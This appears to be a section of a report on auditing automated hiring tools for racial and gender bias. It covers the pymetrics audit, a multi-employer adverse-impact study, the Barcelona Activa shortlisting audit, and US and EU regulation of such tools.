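In summer 2020, Wilson, Mislove and colleagues at Northeastern University examined how pymetrics builds its models. pymetrics paid for the work in full, through a grant to the university, before the auditors delivered their findings. *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* reports that they received the code for seven completed models and the data for one of them. pymetrics had picked five of the seven at random from recent projects.

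The code calculated impact ratios correctly. The auditors also tried to get a biased model through by feeding in manipulated data about an employer's staff, but either the tests flagged the model or the search corrected it. Nothing in the software stopped a data scientist from uploading an untested model. Instead, pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second data scientist, and the auditors considered this safeguard reasonable. They concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit.

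The agreed scope was narrow, however. The auditors did not question the four-fifths rule, examine the company's yearly re-tests on real applicants, or include intersectional groups. pymetrics had been interested in combinations of gender and race, but US regulators did not recognise them, and choosing a less accurate model to protect such groups might have invited a legal challenge. Wilson and colleagues also warned that the bias group might not resemble the applicants for a particular job. In October 2025, *Can AI be Accountable?* still presented the audit as an example of accountable AI done well.

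### Results from 1,746 positions

For *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) obtained the recommendations that pymetrics models made between December 2018 and December 2022. The data cover 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers. They counted a score above 0.5 as a recommendation. Because the average position drew 2,404 applications, they assumed that employers usually rejected applicants who were not recommended.

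They counted a position as having adverse impact if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and the difference was statistically significant after correcting for testing many positions. The pooled ratios below divide each group's overall selection rate by that of white applicants.

| | Pooled selection rate | Pooled impact ratio | Positions tested | Positions with adverse impact | Group's applications that went to those positions |
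|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 47 (5.3%) | 14.7% |
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 82 (10.6%) | 25.9% |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 6 (0.8%) | 1.6% |
| White | 58.3% | 1 | 877 | 4 (0.5%) | 0.8% |

Every pooled ratio is well above 0.8, which agrees with an earlier analysis by pymetrics researchers. But a quarter of applications from Black applicants went to positions with adverse impact on Black people. At those positions, the selection rate for Black applicants was on average 29 percentage points below that of the most selected group. If selection rates had been equal, Black applicants would have received about 11,500 more recommendations and Asian applicants about 29,300 more.

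Chance explains little of this, because the correction is designed to keep false alarms to about 5% of the positions flagged, or roughly four of the 82. Without the correction, the share of positions with adverse impact on Black applicants would be 17.6%. The figure is 10.6% for positions but 25.9% for applications partly because the same gap can be statistically significant in a position with many applicants and not in one with few.

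The percentages cover only the positions tested, where at least 30 applicants had stated their race. About 60% of all applicants have no recorded race, so Bommasani and colleagues expect that they underestimated the total. They probably did underestimate the number of people affected, but the measured gaps could be too large or too small if applicants who state their race differ from those who don't.

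A recommendation is also not a job offer, and adverse impact is not automatically illegal, since an employer can try to justify the test. The data come from a single vendor and don't measure how well applicants would have done the work, so they can't be used to work out how much accuracy the employers would have lost by closing the gaps.

When one vendor screens applicants for many jobs, it can also reject the same person repeatedly. Employers shared 42 of the models, and even different models relied on the same stored games. Of the people who applied to ten positions, 4% were recommended for none, more than if the decisions had been independent. In a simulation, applicants needed 25 applications to bring the risk of being rejected everywhere below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

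### Gender, and gender combined with race

The main analysis covers only race, but an appendix gives results for gender and for combinations:

| | Pooled selection rate | Positions with adverse impact | Group's applications that went to those positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| All women | 55.1% | 1.8% | 0.6% |
| All men | 55.7% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Black women | 53.0% | 8.5% | 43.8% |
| Black men | 52.0% | 9.7% | 35.4% |
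| Asian women | 51.9% | 6.7% | 19.6% |
| Asian men | 54.1% | 5.2% | 19.5% |
| Hispanic women | 56.7% | 1.2% | 2.7% |
| Hispanic men | 56.8% | 1.3% | 4.3% |
| White women | 58.2% | 0.4% | 0.7% |
| White men | 58.3% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

The selection rates do not show an extra disadvantage for Black women, although the figure of 43.8% looks like strong evidence of one. Black women did slightly better overall than Black men, and the interaction Δ, with white men and women as the comparison, is +1 point. For Asian women it is −2 points. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that the disparities follow race, regardless of the applicant's gender.

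The share rises for both Black women and Black men because the comparison is stricter. Each group is now compared with the combination of gender and race that has the highest selection rate at a position, rather than with the race that has the highest rate. Even white applicants' average impact ratio falls, from 0.96 when the groups are races to 0.91 for white women and 0.92 for white men. Some of the larger gaps are real, and some come from noise in the rates of smaller groups. An interaction between gender and race could still exist at particular positions and cancel out in the pooled rates.

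### Why a constraint can fail in use

The impact ratio depends on who applies as well as on the model. Suppose a model selects 50% of the white people and 45% of the Black people in the bias group, a ratio of 0.9. An employer then recruits through a university whose mostly white students do well at the games, and the selection rate for white applicants rises to 60%. If the rate for Black applicants stays at 45%, the ratio falls to 0.75, although the model is the same.

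Re-testing on real applicants should catch this. Wilson and colleagues reproduce pymetrics's written procedure, which tests each position and location separately but skips any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. pymetrics told the auditors that it replaced models that failed. The adverse impact at 82 positions suggests the re-tests did not prevent the problem, but Bommasani and colleagues do not report when pymetrics tested those models or what it did about them.

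Pooling can hide a failure even when the data are complete. In this invented example, one employer has ten jobs, each with 100 white and 100 Black applicants:

| | White applicants selected | Black applicants selected | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One job | 60 of 100 | 36 of 100 | 0.60 |
| The other nine jobs | 540 of 900 | 513 of 900 | 0.95 |
| All ten jobs | 600 of 1,000 | 549 of 1,000 | 0.92 |

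Stanford HAI's summary of the study, *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection*, illustrates the problem using the example of a tool that favours Black applicants for warehouse jobs and disfavours them for finance jobs, so that the two patterns cancel out. Dilution, as in the table, fits the pymetrics data better than cancellation, because only four positions had adverse impact on white applicants and so there were few large gaps in the other direction.

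Missing race data can also hide a gap. For example, a model might select 55% of white applicants, 50% of the Black applicants who state their race, and 35% of those who don't. If 40% of Black applicants state their race, the measured ratio is 50/55 = 0.91, but the model selects 41% of all Black applicants, so the true ratio is 0.75. The measured ratio would be too low if the applicants who withheld their race were selected more often than those who stated it.

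Testing each job separately solves the pooling problem but leaves small samples. The average position in the pymetrics data has about 89 applications from people who said they were Black, of which about 39 came from women. At a selection rate of 50%, the margin of error is 10 percentage points for all Black applicants and 16 for Black women. An employer can combine several years of applications to the same job if the model has not changed. It can also calculate the shortfall within each job and add these up, which gives a more stable total without comparing applicants for different jobs.

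### A public employment agency

In August 2026, an audit of Barcelona Activa, the city's employment agency, found a similar contrast between totals and their parts. The agency's analysts search a commercial platform called TalentClue for suitable candidates and send employers a shortlist. Galdón-Clavell (2026), in *Applied and Filtered*, analysed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies from 2017 to 2022. Women made up 51.5% of registered candidates and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that was not statistically significant. The shortlists were less even:

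| | Women shortlisted | Men shortlisted | Women's rate / men's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-time jobs | 12.1% | 11.7% | 1.03 |
| Full-time jobs | 9.0% | 11.9% | 0.76 |
| Salary under €15,000 | 9.5% | 9.4% | 1.01 |
| €15,000 to €24,000 | 7.4% | 9.5% | 0.79 |
| Over €24,000 | 6.7% | 8.1% | 0.83 |
| Candidates aged 46 to 55 | 10.4% | 13.3% | 0.77 |

Galdón-Clavell argues that an audit of overall results would have missed these gaps. That is true of an audit of hiring, but the table covers shortlisting, which comes earlier. An audit of overall shortlisting would have found a gap of about 6.5 points between men and women in 2017. By 2022 the gap was less than 1.3 points and the share of all candidates who were shortlisted had halved, so the date of an audit would have mattered as much as its level of detail.

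The agency's system was not a constrained classifier, and the audit cannot separate the software's effect from the analysts'. TalentClue lets analysts filter candidates by sex and age, but nobody recorded when they did. The data also lack qualifications and work experience, which might explain some of the gaps. They include country of origin but not race, and 24% of records have no gender. The shortlisting rate was 3.5% for non-binary candidates and 11.9% for men, but the non-binary rate is based on 285 records, about ten of them shortlisted.

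### What the rules ask for

The four-fifths rule applies to one employer's selection for one job, so Bommasani and colleagues tested positions separately. The rule identifies disparities worth investigating. Under Title VII as courts have long applied it, an employer can then defend a test that serves a legitimate business purpose, and the applicant can respond that a less discriminatory alternative exists.

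New York City's Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, requires employers that use an automated tool to screen candidates to have an independent auditor test it every year and to publish a summary of the audit. The New York City Public Advocate's *Artificially Inevitable* (2026) calls the law the first of its kind in the nation. The audit must report impact ratios by sex, by race and for combinations of the two, such as Black women, but the law does not set a minimum ratio.

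The audit may still miss the kind of disparity found at pymetrics. The city's guidance allows a vendor to supply data from several employers, and Bommasani and colleagues point out that its worked example appears to combine all the data. In the table above, pooled selection rates for the eight combinations of race and gender range from 51.9% to 58.3%. The ratio of the lowest to the highest is 0.89, so a pooled audit by race and gender together would have shown ratios above 0.8 for all eight groups.

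Few employers publish audits. Wright and colleagues (2024), whose survey Galdón-Clavell cites, checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 5%, nearly all with ratios above 0.8. The other 95% may not have broken the law, because employers have considerable discretion to decide that it does not cover their software. But employers with bad results have a reason to decide this, so the published results are a poor sample. Enforcement may become stricter. *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, predicts more aggressive action by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces Local Law 144 along with many other rules.

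Federal policy has moved in the opposite direction. In April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which tells agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact. The Justice Department opinion of June 2026, described in the background section, reinterpreted the law itself. According to Knappenberger (2026), in *DOJ concludes employment disparate impact rules unconstitutional*, the opinion presumes that selection tests are job-related. It would require applicants to prove that the test itself caused the disparity and that an equally effective alternative would reduce it.

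Other agencies have followed. Law360's *FTC Abandons Disparate Impact For Discrimination Cases* reports that the Federal Trade Commission has given up disparate-impact cases. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission voted on 21 July 2026 to propose scrapping the reports in which employers describe the make-up of their workforce. *What Isn't Measured Can Be Denied* (Morrissette, 2026) opposes that plan. An agency opinion does not bind the courts, and applicants can still sue. If courts adopted the Justice Department's test, how much accuracy a fairness constraint loses would matter more in such cases, because a constrained classifier that predicts as well as an unconstrained one would be evidence of an equally effective alternative.

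The European Union's AI Act treats software for recruiting and selecting staff as high-risk. Providers will have to manage risks, allow for human oversight and monitor their systems after sale. An amendment has postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Galdón-Clavell notes that EU and Spanish law both prohibit indirect discrimination, but neither has a numerical threshold like four fifths. She also notes that monitoring will be hard in practice because the Act makes the provider responsible for the monitoring plan, while the employer or agency that uses the software holds most of the records of who applied and who was shortlisted. Users can lack information too, as Barcelona Activa did when it could not see how TalentClue matched and ranked its candidates.
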